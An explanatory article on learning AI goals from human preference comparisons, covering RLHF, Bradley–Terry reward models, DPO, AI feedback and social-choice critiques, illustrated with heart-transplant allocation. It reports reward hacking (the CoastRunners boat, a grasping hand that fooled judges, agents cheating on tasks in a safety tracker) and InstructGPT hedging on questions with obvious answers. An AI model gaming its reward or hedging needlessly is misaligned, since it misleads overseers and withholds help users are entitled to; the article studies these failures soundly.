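# Learning acceptable AI decision procedures from human preferences, and checking them

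## Why AI goals are learned from human judgements

Reward learning is a family of methods for giving an AI system a goal that nobody has managed to write down. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, usually by picking the better of two. A second program learns to predict these judgements and turns its predictions into a score, and the system is then trained to score highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) traces the idea to revealed preference theory, the part of economics that infers what people want from what they choose. The method took its present form in 2017. By 2023 the developers of GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat were using it to shape their models' answers.

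A *decision procedure* is the rule a system uses to make a choice in a given situation. A person may have written the rule, like a points table that ranks patients for a transplant, or a machine may have learned it from data. A learned decision procedure is called a *policy*, and it assigns a probability to every available action or possible answer in each situation. *Reinforcement learning* is one way to train a policy. The system being trained, called the agent, takes an action, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Because the reward is the agent's only guide to what it should do, whoever sets it also determines the agent's goal.

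### Why goals resist full specification

A written reward works well in a few cases. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for every winning position, −1 for every losing position and 0 for all others. A player wants to keep the queen only because it helps them win, so the reward doesn't need a separate value for the queen.

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers trained the agent on the score, assuming that a high score would go with a good race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could drive in a large circle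 and repeatedly hit three targets, timing its turns to catch them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, despite repeatedly catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

The agent learned to do very well at the task the score defined, but that task was not racing. This is *reward hacking*: scoring highly on a reward without doing what its designers meant it to measure. DeepMind (2020) attributed this to the points for targets, an instance of reward shaping. An agent rewarded only at the finish line may take a long time to reach it by trial and error, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. These extra rewards are safe if they are "potential-based", which means (roughly) that the agent gains reward for moving to a better position and loses the same amount for moving back. A lap that ends where it began then earns no extra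 reward overall, whereas the targets in CoastRunners gave points on every lap.

A more carefully designed reward would probably have fixed this particular boat, but a small error in the reward can cause a very large error in behaviour. Van Roy shows this with a toy problem taken from work by Marklund and colleagues. An agent sits in a waiting place, where it earns 0 per step and waits 1,000 steps on average for a chance to leave. The way out leads through a halfway house, where the agent loses 1 per step, to a prize worth 100, after which the agent returns to the waiting place. The best policy is to go for the prize at every chance, which earns about 0.1 per step. Now suppose the designer, knowing that the halfway house leads to the prize, assigns it a reward of 5 per step, a twentieth of the prize. Under this reward, an agent earns 5 per step by staying in the halfway house forever and still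 only about 0.1 by repeatedly fetching the prize, so it stays. It then actually loses 1 on every step, which is the worst possible result in this problem.

The designer made a natural mistake by giving credit for a means as if it were an end. Van Roy's result applies to any fixed degree of this confusion, however slight, if the prize is large enough and the wait is long enough.

Ten years after CoastRunners, much more capable agents still behave this way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports how often agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among models of November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. The large differences suggest that developers can reduce cheating considerably, but all three models still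 cheated in some runs.

### Recognising what one cannot define

CoastRunners has a finish line, but some tasks have no such clear marker of success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of teaching a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula computed from the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to construct one, even though anyone can look at a table and see whether it is clean.

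Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expect that human values in general, too, are easier to judge than to define. By values they mean people's preferences in full detail, rather than broad headings such as "happiness" or "loyalty". A written rule about such preferences depends on concepts that the machine must also get right. A rule that mentions gender, for instance, needs a system that can recognise gender, and Irving and Askell cite tests in which commercial classifiers with a 1 percent error rate on white men failed on black women up to 34 percent of the time. People may also have sound intuitions without being able to state the rule behind them. And what they value varies with culture, legal system and situation, so no single list would work everywhere. Irving and Askell propose asking people to compare a large number of particular actions or outcomes and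 say which are better, then training a learning system to find the pattern in their answers.

People can teach a machine a task by demonstrating it, but only if they can perform the task themselves. Demonstrations would have been enough for the boat. Clark and Amodei point out that nearly all human players head for the finish, so an agent that imitated them would have done so too. But people cannot demonstrate movements for a robot with many joints and a very unhuman shape. Christiano and colleagues wanted a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips, so they watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one in each pair. After 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it.

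A *comparison* is a judgement that one of two options is better. People cannot supply the reward at every step, because an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, researchers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a function that scores actions or answers, and then train the agent on those scores. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its surroundings. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped their boat from circling.

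The *judge* is whoever gives the verdict used as reward. The judge is usually a person looking at behaviour, but can also be an AI model. In some schemes, the judge rules on a debate between two AI systems.

### The allocation of donor organs

Most people agree about table-cleaning but not about how to allocate donor organs, so organ allocation is a better test of whether judgements can replace a definition. When a heart becomes available, a decision procedure has to choose which of the patients who could receive it comes first. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 100,000 candidates are on US waiting lists for solid organs, far more than the supply can serve.

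Medical experts have traditionally written explicit rules for allocating donor organs. A newer approach, continuous distribution, gives each patient a composite score, which is a weighted sum of several of the patient's attributes. The United States already allocates lungs this way and is considering it for hearts. The *stakeholders*, the people whom the decisions affect or who answer for them, include patients and their families, surgeons, hospitals and the officials who set the rules.

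The aims of organ allocation can conflict: fewer patients should die while waiting, recipients should live long after the transplant, organs should not have to travel too far, and the system should treat people fairly. Suppose two candidates need the same heart. The first will probably die within weeks without it and has modest prospects with it. The second can wait for some months and would probably live for many years with it. Giving the heart to the first prevents a death on the waiting list but adds fewer years of life. Doctors can estimate the risks and the years, but it is a value judgement how many years of life after a transplant should count for as much as a given risk of dying before one. A composite score has to include a number for this trade-off. People who agree on every aim can still disagree about that number, and most could not name theirs if asked. The US heart system is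 now under review, with the stated goal of bringing its outcomes closer to human values.

A surgeon or a patient who cannot say how much weight each factor should get may still have a firm opinion about which of two patients should come first. A reward model could recover the weights from enough of these opinions, even if nobody could state them. Researchers disagree, however, about whether to ask people to compare pairs of patients or to judge the long-run results of the whole system.

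### Three places where error enters

Casper and colleagues group the problems with RLHF by the step where they arise. People give judgements, a reward model learns from those judgements, and a policy is trained using the reward model. Any of these steps can fail even when the other two work.

The most familiar problem is that people judge poorly. In one case that Casper and colleagues recount, people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object but judged it from flat images. The judges were honest but could not see depth, so the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. More time does not always help, since people who checked machine-written summaries in an experiment by Saunders and colleagues missed over half of the critical errors even with no time limit. Irving and Askell add that some questions require knowledge the judge lacks,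 such as whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice. They also expect direct questions to draw mostly fast, intuitive answers, with the usual biases. A volunteer who chooses between two heart patients from a few lines of description is vulnerable to all of these problems.

Sound judgements can also yield a wrong reward. Christiano and colleagues ran a version of their method on the video game Pong, collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. A program with access to the true score made the comparisons, so none of the judgements were mistaken. The reward model still captured only part of the game, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to endless rallies. Van Roy describes an agent in another game, Montezuma's Revenge, that had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Human judges reasonably prefer clips in which the player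 gets closer to the key. The reward model treated reaching the top of the ladder as valuable in itself, and the agent stopped there. The same thing could happen with hearts. Judges might favour younger patients because they expect them to live longer. A reward model that credits youth itself would then rank a young patient with poor prospects above an older one with good prospects.

Disagreement makes it even harder to fit a reward model. In three RLHF projects that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators agreed with each other or with the researchers between 63 and 77 percent of the time. Fitting a single reward model treats the remaining disagreement as noise, so the model reflects the majority's judgements.

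Even a correct reward does not guarantee a good policy. The policy will face situations that its training did not cover, and it may have learned to pursue something that only coincided with the reward in training. Superhuman game-playing policies have lost badly to opponents designed to exploit a weakness. Zilberstein and colleagues note that in organ allocation, the patients, donor supply and clinical practice all change over the years. A policy that did well on old waiting lists might therefore do badly on new ones, even if everyone still endorsed the reward.

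In practice, failures at the three steps are hard to tell apart, because a policy that trains hard on a reward model tends to exploit its mistakes. Language models trained without a penalty for drifting from their starting point often end up producing nonsense that scores well. It still matters which step failed, because the remedies differ. More comparisons would not have helped the people judging the robotic hand, but a second camera might have. The usual way to check a reward model is to train a policy on it and ask people what they think of the results. A blind spot in the judges therefore undermines both the training and the check.

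Researchers hold five views about these weak points. The simplest is that developers should learn one reward from comparisons and keep improving it. Some researchers reply that stakeholders' preferences conflict, so somebody has to choose openly how to combine them. Others would ask people about results or rules instead of single decisions. For checking, a fourth group would test the learned reward and the resulting behaviour directly, and a fifth would have AI systems debate before a judge. These groups disagree about whether people's judgements reveal what they want, whether judges reach better verdicts after a debate, and whether the checks still work when AI systems train against them.

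## The case for learning one reward from comparisons

The case for a single learned reward starts from the idea that people usually find it easier to judge a result than to produce or define one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan from DeepMind, rests on two assumptions. The first is that a learning system can pick up a user's intentions accurately enough from feedback, just as it can learn to tell cats from dogs without a definition of either. The second is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome takes less labour or insight than producing the right behaviour. If both hold, people can train an agent to do things they cannot do themselves.

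An agent that copies demonstrations seldom ends up far better than its teacher. Leike and colleagues want to allow solutions like Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that changed the course of the game. A judge who looks only at outcomes can reward such a move without having thought of it.

The same argument applies to language models. Developers usually begin by training a model to imitate answers people have written, but questions of politeness, tone and safety rarely have one correct answer, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Most people can say which of two drafts is more tactful, even if they would struggle to write the ideal one. A comparison also shows the model what to avoid, as Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, whereas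 a demonstration only gives it something to copy.

A learned reward also extends a few human judgements to many cases. Christiano and colleagues estimated that theirs cut the need for human feedback about a thousandfold. Leike and colleagues see another advantage in keeping the reward separate from the policy, which is that it distinguishes what the agent should achieve from how it achieves it. Developers can examine the reward without interpreting the agent's behaviour, and can later train a more capable agent on the same reward.

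### From comparisons to a reward

To collect comparisons for a language model, developers have the model write two answers to a prompt and ask a judge which is better. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave much more consistent comparisons than scores. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface with eight levels, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, though training used only which answer the judge preferred. Lambert also advises collecting comparisons on answers from the model in training or a close relative, because models write differently and a reward model needs to be accurate on the answers it will score.

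The next step is to find scores that explain the choices. The usual formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50 percent, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100 percent. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

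A reward model starts with poor scores and improves them by reducing a *loss*, a number that measures how badly it predicted the judgements. For each comparison, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss is close to zero when the winner's score is much higher than the loser's, and large when it is much lower. Minimising the average loss over all the comparisons is the same as choosing the scores that make the observed judgements most probable.

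Suppose 75 of 100 judges prefer A to B. The average loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores satisfies σ(gap) = 0.75, which means exp(gap) = 3, so the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. The loss is then 0.56, compared with 0.69 for equal scores. A gap of 3, which predicts that 95 percent of judges will choose A, raises the loss to 0.80. Overstating a preference can therefore produce a higher loss than ignoring it, and this keeps the scores in line with how divided the judges are.

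The formula also predicts preferences between answers that nobody has compared. If 75 percent of judges prefer B to a third answer C, the gap between A and C is 2 ln 3, and the formula predicts that 90 percent would prefer A to C. In practice, a reward model is a neural network that can score any answer to any prompt, including answers that nobody has judged. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number.

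In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features. Liu and colleagues show that fitting it is then an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. For two heart patients, the features might be the risk of dying on the waiting list and the expected years of life after a transplant. The fitted weights would then show how many years count as much as a given difference in risk.

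Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predictions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged, so it does no harm to training. The formula makes a stronger assumption when it treats one set of scores as the basis for everyone's choices, which in effect turns it into a voting rule whenever judges disagree.

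### From a reward to a policy

In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the policy on the reward model's scores. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those the judges saw, so developers limit reward hacking by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They look for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is an answer and π₀ is the starting model, usually one already trained on demonstrations. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from π₀. It is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the answers the new policy gives, and it equals zero if the two policies are the same. β is the *tilt strength*. A larger β weakens the penalty and lets the reward tilt the policy further. Many papers instead use β for the weight of the penalty,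 which is the inverse of the tilt strength.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The best policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

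The case of two answers shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and A's reward is higher by ln 3, as in the example above. Let p be the new probability of A. Moving a little probability from B to A raises the average reward at a constant rate of ln 3. It also raises the penalty at a rate of (1/β) × ln[p / (1 − p)], which grows as p rises. The best policy sets the two rates equal, so the odds of A to B are 3 to the power β.

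| Tilt strength β | Weight of the penalty, 1/β | Odds of A to B | Chance of answering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |

At a tilt strength of 1, the policy gives A exactly as often as the judges chose it. At 4, it almost never gives B, which a quarter of the judges preferred. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model had favoured B by 9 to 1, a tilt strength of 2 would only have made the two answers equally likely.

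A language model has too many possible answers to compute Z(x), so developers approximate the solution by trial and error. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The best-known algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much the policy can change in each update. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's answers, refit the reward model and train again. Supporters of the method rely on this loop to correct a reward that turns out to be wrong.

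### Video clips in 2017 and instructions in 2022

While the agent practised, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips and kept updating the reward model with the new judgements. A judge could prefer either clip, call them equal or decline to compare them. The researchers assumed that judges choose at random 10 percent of the time, because people make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. They also trained several reward models side by side and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, although in some tasks this worked less well than picking pairs at random.

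To measure success, the researchers used tasks that already had a score and hid the score from the agent. In eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were typically enough for an agent to do nearly as well as one trained on the true score. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, agents learned a good deal in most of them, but the Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of one or two seconds were too confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the real score. Agents rarely overtake another car by accident, so the score gave them little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

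The feedback was also cheap. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. However, the results with human judges come from a single training run per task, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback for two of the robotics tasks and for the backflip.

Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often failed to follow its user's instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. The researchers first trained GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine answers, and each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons for training the reward model. Finally,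 the researchers trained the policy with PPO on 31,000 prompts, without further human labels, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The additional training took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

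The judges often disagreed. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the new group's choices 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for contractors whose judgements they had learned from. The accuracy on the new group was close to the rate at which the training contractors agreed with one another, which is good evidence that the reward captured more than the quirks of particular judges.

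This result is weaker evidence that the reward captured what people in general want. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Ouyang and colleagues say they fitted the model to this group's preferences, not to any broader "human values". Most comparisons were each judged by only one contractor, so the data rarely show which questions divided people.

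InstructGPT also illustrates that a learned reward can generalize in both useful and unwanted ways. Over 96 percent of the training data was in English, yet the model could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code. But it also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected this happened because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The reward model had apparently extended this preference to questions with obvious answers.

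### Help for judges on harder tasks

InstructGPT's contractors could read and judge an answer in a reasonable time. Many tasks that people would like to give AI systems are too long or too technical for this, so Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes a first agent that learns a task from human feedback alone, then helps people evaluate a second agent's work on a more complex task. The second agent helps them evaluate a third, and so on.

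For example, a panel choosing between two policies for allocating hearts could not, without help, trace their effects on thousands of patients. But doctors could judge whether one AI assistant forecasts survival sensibly, whether another finds comparable past patients, and whether a third catches errors in a calculation. Each assistant could therefore learn its job from comparisons doctors can make. The panel would then compare the policies using all three assistants' work.

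The plan requires evaluating a result to be easier than producing it at every stage, but Leike and colleagues acknowledge that checking a simple "yes" to a hard question may take as much work as finding the answer. They propose asking for an explanation too, since explanations are typically easier to check than to produce. A greater difficulty is that every stage relies on feedback from the one before, so an undetected flaw in an early assistant could distort the training of all the later ones. *AI Alignment* adds that, even with good feedback, people would also need tools to look inside the agent and the reward model for deceptive or disastrous behaviour.

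Leike and colleagues presented this as a research direction, with no guarantee of success. They considered only one agent and one user, and set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. They thought the method would work with any user's preferences and any ethical outlook, given enough feedback.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since found ways to simplify or replace each part of the method. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It uses the exact solution for the best policy in reverse. If the reward determines the policy, then the policy also reveals the reward:

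r(x, y) = (1/β) × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + (1/β) × log Z(x)

The last term cannot be computed in practice, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss that contains only the policy and the starting model:

loss = −log σ( (1/β) × { log[π(winner | x) / π₀(winner | x)] − log[π(loser | x) / π₀(loser | x)] } )

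In the two-answer example with a tilt strength of 2, the policy moved from even odds to 9 to 1, so the difference in the curly brackets is ln 9. Half of that is ln 3, and σ(ln 3) is 75 percent, the share of judges who preferred A. Fitting the policy directly to the judgements therefore gives the same 90 percent without reinforcement learning. DPO still assumes one reward for everyone, but stores it inside the policy.

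Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and it did at least as well as PPO. By Lambert's account, DPO became popular among developers of open models in late 2023, once they found that it needed smaller training steps. But Lambert, whose book covers practice up to November 2026, reports that reinforcement learning still wins out over simpler methods, even though it needs much more infrastructure, for reasons that researchers do not fully understand.

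A second change is to have an AI model make the comparisons instead of people, which is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). Anthropic introduced the term with Constitutional AI, a method in which people write a list of principles and a model applies them. The model first criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and developers train it on the revisions. A model then picks the better of two answers according to a principle, and training continues as in RLHF. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found that AI labels gave results comparable to human labels in summarising, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They got better results than with their standard form of RLAIF when a language model scored answers directly during training, without a reward model.

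Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10, while an AI comparison costs less than one cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says, human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgements are consistent but share the same biases, such as a preference for the judge's own writing. Averaging over more comparisons reduces noise but not a shared bias. Some developers therefore send the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model, and companies still treat good human data as a competitive advantage.

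AI judges also made it practical to train on *rubrics*, scoring guides written for a particular prompt. One of Lambert's examples is a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition about ancient mysteries. Its rubric has hard rules, such as requiring exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and looser principles, such as clarity and thoughtful selection. A language model usually writes the rubric, and a judge model applies it to each answer. Rubrics bring back some of the explicit specification that comparisons were meant to avoid, but specifying a good answer to one request is much easier than specifying good behaviour in general.

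When a program can check the answer, developers often don't need a judge. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the policy receives a reward when a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. The Allen Institute for AI combined this with older methods in Tülu 3, released in late 2024, training it on about a million examples to imitate, about a million preference pairs, and then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek's R1 relied much more on checkable problems, but its last stage of training also used reward models learned from preferences.

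Lambert now describes RLHF as one part of a longer process, used mainly for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Value judgements still belong to that part, because there is no correct answer for a program to check them against. For example, a program can check whether an allocation policy ever sends a heart to a patient with an incompatible blood type, but not how many years of life should outweigh a given risk of death on the waiting list.

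## The case for choosing openly how conflicting preferences are combined

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups make decisions when their members want different things. Several researchers in this field object that learning a single reward combines people's conflicting preferences without making the method explicit. If judges disagree only because they make mistakes, averaging their answers brings the reward closer to the truth. But a surgeon and a patient can disagree about which of two candidates should receive a heart transplant without either being mistaken, and then there is no correct answer for averaging to recover. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that reward learning then becomes an *aggregation rule*, a rule that turns several people's preferences into one ranking or score. On this view, developers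 should compare it with other such rules and defend their choice.

### The voting rule inside reward learning

The hidden rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who described it in the 18th century. The *Borda score* of an answer is the chance that a randomly chosen judge prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores if it has unlimited comparisons and can give every answer whatever score fits best. The main step of the proof goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the theorem for RLHF.

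The proof is short. Suppose the fitted scores predict that an answer y wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average, when it really wins 70 percent. Raising y's score a little would then reduce the loss, so this cannot be the best fit. At the best fit, predicted and actual win rates agree for every answer:

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

Here z is a randomly drawn alternative. The right-hand side depends on y only through its reward r(y), and it increases with r(y). So ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

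Suppose 60 percent of judges rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it wins every majority contest. Its Borda score is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6. B loses to A, but everyone prefers it to C, so its score is (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks B first. Its fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, which imply that 58 percent of judges prefer B to A, when in fact 60 percent prefer A. Training can then magnify the error. At a tilt strength of 10, a policy that started with A and B equally likely would give B about 21 times as often as A.

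B may still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 percent of judges rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours widely acceptable answers, and that its critics think it rewards blandness. Their own objection is that developers usually adopt the rule without noticing, by picking a loss function. Many projects also take a majority vote among the judges of each comparison before training, which seems like a routine way to remove noise. A 60 percent preference then enters the data as a unanimous one, and the reward model ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, known as the Copeland rule. Under this rule, A comes first.

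### Near-copies of an answer

An answer's Borda score also depends on which alternatives happen to be in the data. Add three near-copies of A to the example, the same answer in slightly different words, and count a comparison between two copies as a tie, worth half a win to each. A now faces three copies of itself, B and C, and scores (3 × 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.54. B faces four versions of A as well as C, and scores (4 × 0.4 + 1) / 5 = 0.52. A has overtaken B, although no judge has changed their mind. (With two copies, they would have tied.)

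Language models often produce near-copies, since their answers to one prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas. A survey on heart allocation could have the same problem if it drew its cases from hospital records in which one kind of patient is especially common.

Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and colleagues that weights each answer in the loss by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Four versions of A then share roughly the weight that one would have had, so B leads again. If preferences change smoothly between similar answers, adding a near-copy can no longer shift the rewards much. But someone still has to define similarity, because two prescriptions that differ by a decimal point are almost identical as text but not to a doctor.

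### Axioms that learned rewards break

Social choice researchers compare rules by their *axioms*, properties a reasonable rule should have. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, every rule for ranking them violates at least one of a short list of axioms unless one person dictates the result, so choosing a rule means choosing which axiom to give up.

| Axiom | What it requires | Does a single learned reward satisfy it? |
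|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers A to B, A scores higher | Yes with unrestricted scores; not always in practice |
| Majority consistency | If the majority contests produce a consistent ranking, the reward follows it | No |
| Independence | The order of A and B does not depend on other options | No |
| Robustness to near-copies | Adding a near-copy barely changes the scores | Only with a reweighted loss |

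The failure of unanimity is the most surprising, because every standard voting rule satisfies it. Ge and colleagues discovered it in 2024 for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain it using an example with only one judge. The judge values an option at half its first feature plus all of its second. Option a has the features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.01, 0.01). The judge therefore values a at 0.5, b at 0 and c at 0.005, and so prefers a to c and c to b.

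A weighted sum whose weights have a limited total size can misrank these options. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the other options by about a whole unit of the first feature. Options b and c differ by only a hundredth of a unit on each feature, so ranking them wrongly adds almost no error. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the available weight on the first feature and ranks b above c, although the only judge prefers c. With several judges, the limit does not have to be imposed from outside, because large weights add a lot of error on any comparison that divides the judges, so their disagreement keeps the weights small.

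Larger models do not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width if their parameters are bounded. They have in mind methods like Constitutional AI, where each written principle acts as a voter. With such methods, an answer could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive the higher reward. This failure matters less with a large crowd of human judges, who rarely all agree.

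The proposed remedy is to change the data. If the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly, and the two options always differ by the same amount, then a weighted-sum reward respects unanimity, under some further assumptions. Real comparisons are far from meeting these conditions, but developers could select or reweight them to come closer. Majority consistency can fail even with ideal data.

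*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) changes the loss instead. Its version of the Copeland rule uses a loss that flattens out once one answer is clearly ahead, so a large win counts for little more than a narrow one. The paper also gives a loss for the Kemeny rule, which looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. Both losses are smooth enough for ordinary training. The main guarantee for the Copeland loss is that it favors the majority's choice on any single pair. The standard loss does that too, and goes wrong only when one set of scores has to fit many pairs, so the guarantee is weaker support than the rule's name suggests.

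Some disagreements can't be matched by a reward model's scores, whatever loss is used to train it. Suppose two thirds of judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which can happen even if every judge is consistent. To match these figures, each answer would have to score ln 2 more than the next. The three differences would then add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a more detailed reward model can make this problem worse, because it distinguishes answers that a cruder model treats as identical, which exposes more of these cycles. On real preference data, including ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

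### What comparisons hide about strength of feeling

Even a rule that satisfies good axioms can make people worse off than necessary, because a comparison does not show how strongly the judge prefers one answer to the other. In the earlier example, 60 percent of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Suppose each group gets a *utility* (a number for how good an answer is for them) of 1 from its first choice, 0.5 from its second and 0 from its third. B then has the higher average utility, at 0.7 against 0.6 for A. If the majority's utility for B falls to 0.1, the rankings stay the same, but A now has the higher average, at 0.6 against 0.46.

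*Distortion* measures how much a method can lose in this way. It is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people may get as little as half the average utility they could have had. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) traces the concept to Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006). Without assumptions about utilities, no rule that always picks a definite winner has bounded distortion.

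Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, reach less pessimistic results by assuming Bradley–Terry noise, in which a person whose utilities for two options differ by d picks the better one with probability σ(ηd). The noise helps because people who hardly care choose almost at random, while people who care a lot nearly always pick the option they prefer. Win rates therefore contain some information about strength of feeling, and how much depends on η.

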